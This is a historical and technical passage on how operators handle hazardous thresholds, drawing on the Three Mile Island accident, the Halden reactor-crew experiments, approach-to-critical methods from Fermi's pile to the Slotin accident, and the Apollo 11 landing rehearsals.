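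The instruments misled the operators. A light on the control panel showed whether the valve was receiving a signal to open, but not whether it was open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators believed the valve had closed. They also used the water level in the pressuriser to judge how much water the reactor held. This normally works. But as the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water.

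The operators' training had stressed the danger of letting the pressuriser fill completely. A full pressuriser has no cushion of steam, so a small change in temperature can cause a pressure surge that damages the pipes. When the water level rose, the operators therefore cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and were replacing the lost water. A supervisor arriving for the next shift eventually suspected the relief valve, and the operators closed a backup valve behind it. By then the core was overheating, and about half of it melted.

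The operators had trained on a simulator belonging to the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. At that time it could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure, so they could not have practised for that combination. Like the American Airlines pilots who practised for exaggerated wake turbulence, they had learned from a simulator that behaved differently from the real machine.

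### The warning from Davis-Besse

The crew at Davis-Besse had met the same combination of readings on 24 September 1977. According to records of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, the relief valve there received nine signals to open and close within 40 seconds and then stuck open, and the reactor's pressure fell from 155 bar to 60 in about 21 minutes. A later NRC review attributed the valve's failure to a relay missing from its control circuit.

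The crew made the same mistake with the emergency pumps, but after about 20 minutes they realised the valve was open, and they closed the backup valve. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, defends the Three Mile Island operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

Devanney's *A Little Background*, which draws on Derivan's account, describes how two people at Babcock & Wilcox tried to pass the lesson on. On 1 November 1977 an engineer, Joe Kelly, sent colleagues a memo suggesting that the company tell its customers about the incident. The department responsible for training and procedures replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out well. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo, but no warning went out in time.

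The flood of reports that Perrow describes is a better excuse for the regulator than for the manufacturer, because some people at the manufacturer understood the incident, but their colleagues judged the operators' decision by its harmless result.

President Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that equipment failures started the accident and helped to hide the plant's true condition, and that the operators' mistakes then turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious one. The commission put only part of the blame on the operators. It found that their training was "deficient and left them unprepared", and criticised unclear procedures and the industry's failure to learn from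 earlier incidents.

### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before Three Mile Island, operators used event-based procedures. They first had to diagnose the problem, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump, and then turn to the instructions for it. A wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions, as can also happen with a surgical team's crisis checklists.

With a symptom-based procedure, the crew monitors a few vital functions, such as whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, whether water covers the core, and whether something is carrying the heat away. If one is in danger, the crew restores it, whatever the cause. For example, crews may now cut back the emergency pumps only if several conditions hold, including that the reactor's pressure has stopped falling and the water is safely below its boiling point. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the pumps while the pressure was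 still falling. This rule would have forbidden that, even though they had not found the leak.

A complete loss of feedwater shows how such a procedure works. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes a version for a reactor with three steam generators:

1. The crew sees that the steam generators are getting too little water and turns to the procedure for lost heat removal.
2. The crew tries to restore feedwater from any available source. One possibility is a condensate pump, which normally supplies the main feedwater pumps. It is weaker than they are, so the crew must first lower the pressure in the steam generators.
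3. Meanwhile, the crew watches the reactor's pressure and the water level in each steam generator.
4. If the level drops below 12% in two of the three, or the reactor's pressure climbs too high, the crew starts "bleed and feed". It turns on the emergency pumps and opens the relief valves on the pressuriser, so that cold water flows in and hot water and steam flow out.

In step 4, the crew deliberately causes the kind of leak that ruined the Three Mile Island reactor, but this time pumps replace the lost water. Crews would much rather restore the feedwater, because bleed and feed spills radioactive water inside the reactor building. The 12% limit sets in advance how long they may keep trying, much as V1 sets how long pilots may still choose to abort a takeoff.

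Many plants combine the two approaches. A crew that recognises a burst tube in a steam generator follows a procedure written for that accident, while one member keeps checking the vital functions. If one of these functions is in serious danger, the crew switches to the procedure for restoring it.

### Simulators, requalification and INPO

In 1987 the NRC adopted licensing rules that led nearly every American plant to install a replica of its own control room. Operators can practise there with the same panels and written procedures they use at work. They must also requalify continually, in a programme that repeats at least every two years. It includes a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year.

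The NRC also required each shift to have an adviser with engineering training. In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney dismisses such changes as superficial because they left the regulator's incentives unchanged. That criticism is about government regulation, though, and an adviser could still help a crew that has settled on the wrong explanation.

In December 1979 the companies that run the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO also accredits training programmes. It collects reports of incidents, picks out the important ones and warns every plant about them, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse. INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, which may encourage plant staff to be frank but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the system works.

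No American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

3/4,500 = 1/1,500

or one meltdown in every 1,500 reactor-years. With about 95 reactors running, that would still allow one every 16 years. The plants also improved their equipment after 1979, adding instruments that show whether a relief valve is really open, for example. The good record therefore cannot show how much the training contributed.

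### Repeating, marking and checking

Control room crews also follow routines that catch small slips. When a supervisor tells an operator to close a valve, the operator repeats the instruction, including the valve's number, and waits for the supervisor to confirm it before acting. If the operator mishears "fifteen" as "sixteen", the supervisor can correct the mistake before the operator touches anything.

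Operators typically keep their place in a procedure by circling a step's number when they start it and striking it through when they finish. This solves the problem that the interrupted Republic Airlines crew had, but *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports that operators in simulators sometimes misread or skipped clear instructions even when they were signing off each step.

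In independent checking, a second person goes to the equipment separately and confirms its position. Three Mile Island had shown the need for this too. The backup feedwater pumps started that morning, but somebody had left two valves shut, probably after a test two days earlier, and the operators took eight minutes to notice.

Suppose an operator leaves one valve in 1,000 in the wrong position, and a checker overlooks one wrong valve in ten. Together they leave one in 10,000 wrong. But if the checker trusts the operator and barely looks, the rate stays close to one in 1,000. If nobody can undo a step, the checker has to confirm that it is the right valve before the operator moves it.

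### Fourteen crews at Halden

The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, tested how well licensed operators handle accidents using symptom-based procedures. Fourteen crews from one European plant took part. Each crew had three members, fewer than in their own control room, and worked at computer screens instead of their usual panels. They received some training on the differences beforehand. Every crew faced two accidents, each in a simple and a complicated version, without knowing in advance what would happen.

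One accident was a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water from the reactor leak into the steam system. In the simple version, radiation alarms pointed to the leak. In the complicated version, a steam pipe broke at the same time and the radiation readings failed.

The other accident was a complete loss of feedwater. In the complicated version, two of the three level gauges stuck just above 12%, so the crew would never see the level at which they should start bleed and feed. A condensate pump was also running but was too weak to help, which the crew did not know. Because of simulator problems, the researchers could analyse only ten crews in this accident.

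The table gives the number of crews that failed at each task, according to the NRC.

| Task | Simple version | Complicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator in time | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure correctly and in time | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency pumps when appropriate | 0 of 14 | Not tested |
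| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes, indicator reading "open" | Not tested | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes, indicator reading "closed" | Not tested | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start it within 25 minutes of their running dry | No crew needed to | 0 of 7 |

The relief valve test closely resembles Three Mile Island. The crews had opened the valve to lower the pressure, and it did not close fully afterwards. Every crew with an accurate indicator shut off the leak in time, and no crew with a false one did. But the leak was small, and the crews had only five minutes to find it. Clearer signs would have appeared later, so the result does not show that the crews would have missed the leak for two hours.

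The crews that failed to start bleed and feed were mostly busy trying to get water from the condensate pump. Some looked only at the current level readings. A graph of the past few minutes would have shown that two steam generators had unexpectedly stopped emptying. Operators in two crews suspected the gauges, but one crew kept working on the pump and the other crew's supervisor disagreed with the operators. The crews practised this emergency once every six years, compared with twice a year for a burst tube.

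Even the three successes are less impressive than they look. Two crews accidentally raised the reactor's pressure, which gave them the other reason to start bleed and feed. Only one crew recognised that the gauges were wrong. That crew didn't start bleed and feed until the level had fallen to 3%, and an expert gave it the lowest possible rating for waiting so long after noticing the fault.

With a symptom-based procedure, the crew doesn't have to diagnose the accident, but it still has to notice when an instrument is wrong. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes operators who followed the procedure literally, even waiting for the plant to get worse so that it would meet a written condition. Repeating instructions back could not solve this problem either. The NRC found both good and bad communication among the crews in the complicated loss of feedwater,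 but the quality of communication had no consistent effect on whether they succeeded.

### How well analysts predicted the failures

Serious accidents are too rare for anyone to count how often operators fail in them. Plants and regulators therefore estimate the probability of failure with human reliability analysis (HRA), which accounts for factors such as time pressure, training and the clarity of the instruments. The main purpose of the Halden study was to test these methods. Thirteen teams produced 14 sets of predictions without seeing the crews' results.

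The teams generally recognised that the complicated versions were harder. But their estimates for the same task differed by a factor of up to about 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the loss of feedwater, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest estimates. Many teams were also too optimistic about the hardest tasks. One team had assumed that a crew following a symptom-based procedure would diagnose a burst tube correctly, but in the complicated version half the crews failed to do so in time.

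The teams were too pessimistic about recovery. They usually assumed that a crew that had failed to start bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry would probably keep failing. All seven crews started it within the next 25 minutes, though one had only a minute to spare. They had something close to a retry, with more time and new evidence. By then the gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to see, and the crews that had been pumping condensate had lost the pump.

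*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up at an American plant. Four crews of five operators used the plant's training simulator, and nine teams of analysts made predictions after visiting the plant and interviewing its trainers.

| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Protect the main coolant pumps' seals after losing their cooling, amid alarms from a failed electrical panel | 4 of 4 |
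| Isolate a burst tube that followed a loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 |
| Start bleed and feed despite a false reading of feedwater flow | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a burst tube with no complications | 0 of 3 |

The third result is encouraging because all four crews worked out that no water was arriving, even though the false reading also kept the plant's computer from warning that heat removal was in danger. At Halden, most crews had failed when false readings hid the need for bleed and feed, but the two results are hard to compare because the American crews had up to 45 minutes and different instruments.

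The predictions varied less than in the Halden study, perhaps because some analysts had taken part in both. Many teams still underestimated the hardest task. Liao and colleagues attribute this partly to shallow analysis and partly to what the teams had inferred from interviews at the plant. According to the NRC, teams using the same method sometimes arrived at similar probabilities for different reasons. Such agreement is weak evidence that the number is right, and the plant's staff cannot tell from it which weakness to fix.

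### From the simulator to a real plant

A failure rate of 7 in 10 at Halden does not mean that real crews fail in 70% of emergencies. The researchers chose unusually hard combinations of faults and often set stricter time limits than a normal risk assessment would. The crews were also short-handed. In most cases, a crew that missed a limit completed the task later and kept the reactor under control.

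The rate applies only once those faults have occurred. Suppose that a reactor loses all its feedwater once in 1,000 years, and that two level gauges stick in this misleading way in one such accident out of 1,000. The chance that a crew starts bleed and feed too late for this reason is then

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 0.7 = 0.0000007

per year, or less than one in a million. This multiplication could give far too low a figure if one cause can produce both faults, as when a single electrical failure stops the pumps and disables the gauges.

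A simulator can also make crews look better than they would be in a real emergency, because they expect trouble and know that nobody is in danger. Even without this bias, the successes would be weak evidence, since when none of 14 crews fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still nearly one in five. The experiments are much more useful for finding what causes mistakes, such as a false valve indicator or a supervisor absorbed in a hopeless repair, and a plant can correct these without knowing the exact failure rate.

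Davis-Besse had a real loss of feedwater on 9 June 1985. The main supply failed, then an operator's slip and several equipment faults stopped the backup pumps. The steam generators boiled dry. The procedure called for bleed and feed, but the supervisor held off, expecting to have feedwater again within minutes. The crew restored it in time, and the core was unharmed. The relief valve also stuck open, as it had in 1977, but this time an operator soon closed the backup valve as a precaution.

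## Starting a nuclear reactor in measured steps

People starting a new reactor set their own pace, unlike operators in an emergency, who have to keep up with the plant. They don't know exactly how much fuel will sustain a chain reaction, and overshooting that amount by a few percent could kill anyone nearby. But they can measure how close they are getting and use this to work out the threshold before they reach it.

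### The multiplication factor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which is called fission, the nucleus releases energy and usually two or three new neutrons. Some escape the fuel, nuclei absorb others without splitting, and the rest cause more fissions. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one.

The Nuclear Criticality Safety Program's training course *Water Moderated Critical Experiments* (2015) gives k for bare spheres of uranium-235. If 100 neutrons start out in a 25 kg sphere, 60 escape and 32 cause fissions, which produce 80 new neutrons. So k is 0.8, and the chain reaction dies out. In a 50 kg sphere only 50 escape, because a larger sphere has less surface area relative to its volume. The 100 neutrons produce another 100, so k is 1 and the reaction sustains itself, a state physicists call critical. In a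 100 kg sphere k is 1.2, and the reaction grows.

The surroundings matter too. Water, metal or even a person's hands can bounce escaping neutrons back into the fuel, which raises k.

### Predicting the critical point

Below k = 1, a chain reaction cannot sustain itself, but it still amplifies neutrons from another source. Suppose that a source adds S neutrons in every generation. Their descendants number kS in the next generation, k²S in the one after that, and so on. The total present at any time is

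S(1 + k + k² + …) = S/(1 − k)

The fuel therefore multiplies the source by M = 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Each time the gap between k and 1 halves, the count rate on a neutron detector doubles.

M rises so steeply near the end that it is hard to extrapolate. Its inverse, 1/M, equals 1 − k and falls to zero at the critical point. People therefore plot 1/M against the amount of fuel and extend the line to see where it reaches zero. They find 1/M by dividing the starting count rate by the current one. For example:

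| Fuel elements loaded | Counts per second | 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 125 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 167 | 0.6 |

The value falls by 0.2 for every 10 elements, so it should reach zero at 50, which is 30 more than the team has loaded. If no step may cover more than half the remaining distance, the team can add 15 elements, for a total of 35. If the line is straight, the detector should then read about 333 counts per second. A much higher reading would mean that the critical point comes before 50 elements, and the team would plan a smaller next step.

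Harms, Knief and colleagues (2012) teach this rule in *Hands-On Criticality Safety Training at Sandia National Laboratories*. They set each new loading halfway between the current loading and the projected critical loading. These are the readings from one detector in their experiment.

| Fuel rods loaded | Count | Projected critical number |
|---|---|---|
| 836 | 6,130 | – |
| 895 | 9,237 | 1,011 |
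| 950 | 15,377 | 1,033 |
| 989 | 24,647 | 1,054 |
| 1,022 | 48,744 | 1,056 |
| 1,039 | 98,406 | 1,056 |
| 1,047 | 165,607 | 1,059 |
| 1,055 | 626,813 | 1,058 |

The steps shrank from 59 rods to 8. The last step went slightly past the midpoint, apparently because 8 rods was the smallest addition the procedure allowed.

Staff load the rods by hand, but only while the tank around them is empty, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons cause fission more readily. After each addition, everyone leaves the room before the operators fill the tank and raise the control rod, which absorbs neutrons. They take the count, drain the tank and lower the rod before anyone goes back in.

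### When the line bends

In practice the plot is usually a curve, according to *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments* (2000). If it falls steeply at first and then flattens, early projections are too low, which is the safe direction. This happened at Sandia, where the first projection was 47 rods lower than the last. If the plot starts shallow and then steepens, early projections are too high, and a team that trusts them may overshoot.

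An exercise in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993) has a plot of the second kind. An operator pulls a control rod out of a reactor, and the count rate rises from 50 per second to 55 after two inches. Extending the line from those two points puts the critical point at 22 inches, but the full set of readings puts it at about 13. The first few inches of a control rod's travel typically have little effect because few neutrons reach the edge of the core. An operator following the half-distance rule would next pull the rod to 12 inches, which is still short of critical despite the bad projection, but only by about an inch.

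Reading the detector too soon can also mislead people. When the reactor is close to critical, the count takes a long time to level off after each step. An early reading is too low and makes the threshold look farther away than it is.

### Chicago Pile-1

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team used this method to build the first nuclear reactor, in a squash court under a stadium at the University of Chicago. The reactor was a pile of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium in them, which the team built layer by layer in late 1942. They had already built 30 smaller piles that could not sustain a chain reaction.

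*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile each night, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity in the morning. The reading would have risen as the pile grew even if k had stayed below 1 at every size, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading. The result was 390 at layer 15, 229 at layer 29, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A line through the last two points reaches zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped at layer 57.

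Well before that, they had put in strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. Any one strip could keep the pile below critical. They took the strips out once a day, with precautions, to check how close the pile was to critical.

The measurements mattered because the design calculations were inaccurate. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* reports that the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates. A team that relied on those estimates instead of measuring could have made the pile critical by accident.

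On 2 December they set out to start the reaction deliberately. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes the precautions. One set of control rods worked automatically. A weighted emergency rod hung from a rope, and a physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope. Three more people waited above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. Each group rehearsed its part.

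With the other rods out, George Weil moved the last one by hand. At 10:37 Fermi told Weil to pull it out until 13 feet remained in the pile. Fermi then pointed to the place on the chart where the pen would level off, and a few minutes later it levelled off there. They repeated this through the morning, a foot or six inches at a time, and Fermi predicted every reading correctly. At about 11:35 the automatic rod slammed in because somebody had set its trip point too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

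In the afternoon, after several more steps, Fermi asked for the rod to be pulled out another foot and told a colleague that this time the trace would keep climbing. Over the next few minutes he calculated the rate of rise several times. It stayed constant, which meant that the growth was exponential and k was above 1. They let the pile run for 28 minutes, and its power reached about half a watt. According to the Department of Energy's account, Fermi then ordered the emergency rod in, but Fermi wrote in his own report that the automatic safety device ended the run.

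### The margin from delayed neutrons

With all the control rods withdrawn, k in the Chicago pile was about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled about once a minute, slowly enough for Weil to control it by hand. A neutron in such a pile lasts about a thousandth of a second, so if every neutron had emerged at the moment of fission, the intensity would have doubled roughly every second.

The reaction was slower because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge typically several seconds later, as the fragments of split nuclei decay. While k exceeds 1 by less than that fraction, the reaction can grow only as fast as these delayed neutrons arrive. If k exceeds 1 by more than that, the reaction can grow without them, too fast for anyone to stop.

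The margin is thin. The Nuclear Criticality Safety Program (2021) describes a class in which trainees stack uranium foils between plastic plates. Before an addition that should take the stack past critical, they have to predict k with the formula

k = (foils in the stack / foils needed for critical)^0.3

The exponent is only an estimate for that stack. If it is right, 2% too many foils would give a k of about 1.006, which would use up nearly all the margin.

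### Daghlian and Slotin

At Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, physicists assembled nearly critical masses of plutonium by hand. Plutonium fission produces a smaller share of delayed neutrons than uranium-235 fission, and in solid metal each generation of neutrons lasts only about a hundred-millionth of a second.

On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere to reflect neutrons back into it. The only other person there was a security guard. In the usual account, the counters showed that one more brick would take the assembly past critical, and Daghlian dropped the brick onto it while pulling back. He died less than four weeks later. Malenfant (1996) notes in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* that because Daghlian took the stack apart after the accident, there was no reliable way to reconstruct what had happened.

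The laboratory then banned people from doing hazardous experiments alone. Several other people were in the room with Louis Slotin when he did one on 21 May 1946. Malenfant reprints a report that one of them, Raemer Schreiber, wrote a week later. A colleague who was going to run experiments during Slotin's absence asked for a demonstration, and Slotin offered to do one "in about two minutes". It involved lowering a beryllium shell over a plutonium core. Schreiber expected a slow approach and went on with other work. Two or three minutes later, he saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat.

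The shell had slipped and closed the gap. Accounts generally agree that Slotin had been holding the gap open with a screwdriver. He stopped the reaction by throwing the shell off within a few tenths of a second, but died nine days later.

In both accidents, the counters were running and the physicists understood what a rising count meant. But when the brick and the shell fell, there was no time to stop and take a reading. Schreiber thought the neutrons had multiplied too fast for any safety device then in use at Los Alamos to stop them.

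Schreiber also doubted that new rules would help, since Slotin had nominally followed the existing ones. Most of the people in the room with Slotin knew enough to object, but nobody did. Schreiber proposed a dry run without plutonium before each assembly, and an observer whose job was to stop anything that looked dangerous. He also proposed that people move to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous. This was an early remedy for the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan later described at NASA.

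### Moving people out of the room

After Slotin's accident, the laboratory suspended all hand assembly until it had built a place to do the work by remote control. Hugh Paxton writes, in a history in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (1992), that wartime urgency had kept the work manual until then. Los Alamos moved its operators away from the experiments, and Oak Ridge and Hanford put their experiments in shielded cells.

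Experimenters still overshot criticality. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists a 1956 burst at Los Alamos that came from assembling uranium foils too quickly and did no damage. *Criticality Accidents* describes a team that was adding uranium solution in small steps when it noticed air trapped in a tube. The team went past critical while trying to remove the air by remote control, because clearing the tube also changed how much solution was in the sphere.

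The American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000) accepts that critical experiments are more likely than power reactors to have an accident. The experiments build up little radioactive waste, so shielding is enough to protect people. By operating remotely, laboratories could withstand mistakes that would otherwise have been fatal, which made something like a retry possible.

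But shielding doesn't stop the reaction, and Schreiber had warned that a remote assembly without a fast shutdown device might explode. In May 2026 the American Nuclear Society confirmed in *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* that each automatic safety device must be able to shut the assembly down by itself.

People still do part of the work by hand. Lab Manager's *'Criticality' Experiments Enhance Nuclear Safety, Security, and Effectiveness* describes a team that stacked plutonium layer by layer and took a count after each one. When the count reached a set level, they split the stack in two, left the room and had a machine bring the halves together.

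### What the method needs

Measured steps work only if some measurable signal changes early enough before the threshold for people to act on it. A surgeon has no instrument whose reading rises as the scissors approach the wrong duct, and people disagree about whether AI development gives any such signal.

People also need a theory that lets them predict where the threshold is. Before Challenger, engineers could measure the erosion of the shuttle's O-rings after each flight, but they had no reliable way to predict how much erosion, at what temperature, would destroy the vehicle. Before each move of the control rod, Fermi could predict where the pen would stop. If a prediction had been wrong, the team would have known to halt while k was still below 1.

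Finally, each step has to be small enough to stop and, if possible, to undo. The *Procedure for Critical Experiment* for the Raleigh research reactor in North Carolina, which ran on a uranium solution, told operators to be ready to withdraw whatever they had just added. They were to start with 400 grams of uranium-235, a little over half the predicted critical mass of 715 grams, and then add about 100 grams at a time, recalculating before each step. Once they were within 5% of the critical mass, they were to add smaller amounts.

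People can back away safely only if they know which direction reduces reactivity. In another of the Sandia experiments, Harms and colleagues started with two halves of a reactor core touching under water and moved them apart. The neutron count rose twelvefold as the gap widened to about 2.6 cm, because water filled the gap and slowed the neutrons. The count fell only when they moved the halves farther apart.

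## The Apollo 11 landing and its rehearsals

Astronauts descending to the Moon have about 12 minutes of flight and can't pause, unlike people loading a reactor with fuel, who can stop after each step to take a reading. NASA's Apollo programme first landed people on the Moon on 20 July 1969, and its planners settled as many decisions as they could before launch. They had learned this habit on Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space. According to *Bill Tindall, Master Integrator of Gemini and Apollo* (Goodman, 2023), one planning branch spent about 90% of its effort on Mercury preparing for things to go wrong.

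### Writing the mission rules

A mission rule specified the response to a possible failure. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) describes the rules as agreements among managers, astronauts, contractors and the flight controllers, who monitored the spacecraft from Houston. Controllers began writing the detailed rules about six months before a launch and tested them in simulations during the last three months. They often found in these simulations that a rule would not work because the data arrived too late, and they rewrote it.

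Keyser gives the example of an argument about telemetry, the stream of instrument readings that a spacecraft sends to Earth. Planners found that at some landing sites, the lunar module would lose telemetry between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. Managers refused to change the module because of the weight, cost and delay. The astronauts thought voice contact was enough and did not want to turn the spacecraft to point its antenna. The controllers wanted telemetry all the way down. After the group discussed what could fail during a gap, the astronauts agreed to turn the spacecraft if necessary. The controllers later concluded from simulations that they could tolerate gaps, provided they had enough data for each go/no-go decision.

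Bill Tindall, who ran many of these arguments, describes them in *Techniques of Controlling the Trajectory*. The meetings were often emotional because participants were setting the limits that would decide when to abandon a mission. Tindall's groups always chose a number, even if it was an educated guess, and kept it until somebody offered a better one. That gave people who disliked a decision a specific number to argue against.

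One limit concerned the gyroscopes that tracked which way the lunar module was pointing. An error of 1° in pitch (nose up or down) would still allow a landing if the landing radar was working, but an error of just 0.5° would make it impossible to abort safely. The astronauts aligned the system about an hour and a half before the descent, so the fastest acceptable drift was

0.5° / 1.5 hours ≈ 0.33° per hour

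The planners used the stricter requirement, so that a crew would not start a landing that it could not abandon.

The equipment a crew needed also changed as the mission went on. These are some of Tindall's requirements for three go/no-go decisions in lunar orbit.

| Equipment | Undocking | Moving to a lower orbit | Starting the landing burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar module's landing radar | Required | Required | Required |
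| Lunar module's rendezvous radar | Required | Required | Not required |
| Command module's computer | Required | Required | Not required |

The rendezvous radar helped the lunar module find the command module, which would take the astronauts home. If the radar failed while the two craft were still docked, they could stay together. Once they had separated and the descent had begun, a radar failure was no reason to stop, because the astronauts would have to return to the command module without the radar whether they landed or not.

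The rules for handling a failure changed five minutes into the descent. Kranz and Covington, in *Flight Control in the Apollo Program*, explain that until then, the lunar module could return to orbit on its descent engine, and controllers preferred to abort after a serious failure. After that, it had too little descent fuel to return this way, so aborting meant dropping the lower half of the craft and using a separate ascent engine. Controllers then preferred to land, spend up to two hours studying the fault, and take off normally. Like V1, the five-minute mark changed which choice was safer after a failure, but the crew still had a planned way to abort, unlike pilots past V1.

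### The people who invented failures

NASA had a separate team to invent failures for the controllers and astronauts to handle. In *The Early Days of Simulation and Operations*, Miller (2013) recalls the team's work from its start in 1959. Its members could fail a valve, corrupt a reading, or tell a controller to pretend he had just had a heart attack and leave the room. They rarely considered how likely a failure was, but they always left the controllers a workable response.

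Controllers complained that some simulated failures were unrealistic. They dismissed as impossible one exercise in which the control centre at Cape Canaveral lost all power. Later, several weeks before a crewed flight, a bulldozer cut the centre's power cables and shut it down for hours. The centre that built the Saturn rockets objected to simulating the loss of two second-stage engines until it happened on a real flight.

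By Apollo, the simulations were a large operation. At the busiest point before Apollo 11, about 175 contract staff worked on the simulators' software and 200 more on the hardware, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*.

Gene Kranz, the flight director for the landing, described the training in a 1999 interview for the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project. Dick Koos, the simulation supervisor, led the people who devised the simulated faults. Simulation supervisors sat in on planning meetings and noted where people had disagreed or settled a question because they were tired. They built exercises around those decisions.

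Kranz's team did well at first, so Koos made the exercises harder. Close to the surface, the lunar module could be falling too fast for any abort to save it. Whether an abort would still work depended on the module's height and speed, and the controllers were seeing data about three seconds old. For a couple of weeks, they either waited too long and crashed or aborted when they could have landed. Kranz's bosses listened in from their offices and kept telephoning, so he fitted a switch to silence the phone.

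### The abort that was not needed

Koos's most important exercise came on 5 July 1969, 11 days before launch, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*. During a simulated descent, the lunar module's computer displayed alarm 1201. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, did not know what it meant and called an abort.

Kranz was furious with Koos for spoiling one of the last practice landings. In the debriefing, Koos told the controllers they had been wrong to abort. He said they should have checked whether the computer was still guiding the spacecraft, tracking its position and firing its jets, and carried on unless something else had failed. They didn't believe him, but Kranz told Bales to work out a rule for every program alarm. Bales phoned that night to say Koos was right. The next day, the team practised alarms for four more hours.

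Jack Garman, a computer specialist who supported Bales, had helped the trainers think of such faults, according to an interview quoted by collectSPACE (2016). He then wrote out the alarms and responses in pencil and kept the sheet under the plexiglass on his console. In *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing*, Garman describes the sheet as the official result of the study that followed the aborted simulation.

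*Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (Adler, 1998), written by one of the computer's programmers, explains what the alarms meant. Every job the computer ran needed one of seven small blocks of memory, and some jobs also needed one of five larger blocks. If no large block was free, the computer displayed alarm 1201. If no small block was free, it displayed 1202. In either case it restarted, resumed the essential jobs close to where they had stopped, and dropped the rest. The programmers had tested this thoroughly before the flight. A 1201 or 1202 alarm therefore showed that the computer was overloaded and that its protection against overload was working.

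### The landing on 20 July

Before a critical step, the flight director polled the controllers, and each answered "go" or "no-go" for the systems they were watching. Kranz could postpone the descent only once, by one orbit. Just before the poll, the telemetry dropped out. He waited about 40 seconds, got a brief burst of data, and told the controllers to decide on the last good readings they had.

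Before the flight, some managers wanted a precise rule for how much telemetry a landing required, partly so that they could find the cause of a crash. Kranz and his superior, Chris Kraft, persuaded them to leave the decision to the flight director's judgement. A stricter rule might have forced Kranz to postpone the landing.

Everyone answered "go", though Bales warned that an error in the spacecraft's speed was already halfway to the limit for an abort. Nobody knew yet that air left in the tunnel between the two spacecraft had caused the error by giving the lunar module a small push when they separated. The error stayed constant during the descent, so Bales let the landing continue. The error carried the astronauts past their planned landing point, towards a field of boulders.

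A little over five minutes into the descent, alarm 1202 appeared. The mission commander, Neil Armstrong, asked Houston for a reading on it. Bales and the specialists supporting him checked the functions that Koos had listed, found nothing wrong, and told Kranz to continue. They also had to watch how often the alarm came back, because a rapid series could make the computer stop and wait for instructions, which would force the crew to abort. At the same time, other controllers were deciding whether to trust the landing radar.

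The computer raised five alarms and restarted each time. Eyles (2004), in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, attributes the alarms to a fault in the connection to the rendezvous radar. The fault used about 13% of the computer's time. Adler, writing from memory, blames wrongly set radar switches. The planners had correctly decided that the astronauts could land without this radar, but had not foreseen that it could overload the computer during the landing. Perrow calls such a hidden connection interactive complexity.

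Fuel was the final worry. A sensor showed when the lunar module had enough left for 120 seconds of hovering. After that, a controller watched a trace of Armstrong's throttle and estimated the remaining time in his head. Kranz recalled thinking, with 30 seconds left, "No matter what happens, I'm not going to call an abort." His decision was defensible because the astronauts could see the ground and he could not, but it also shows how easily people can set aside a limit when they are close to finishing. The controller was about to call 15 seconds when Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin touched down.

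The astronauts were still not committed to staying. Kranz polled the controllers again almost at once, and once more about ten minutes later, for a "stay" or "no stay". A "no stay" at either poll would have sent the astronauts straight back up to the command module. After the second poll, they had to wait for the command module to come round again before they could leave.

### How much the preparation helped

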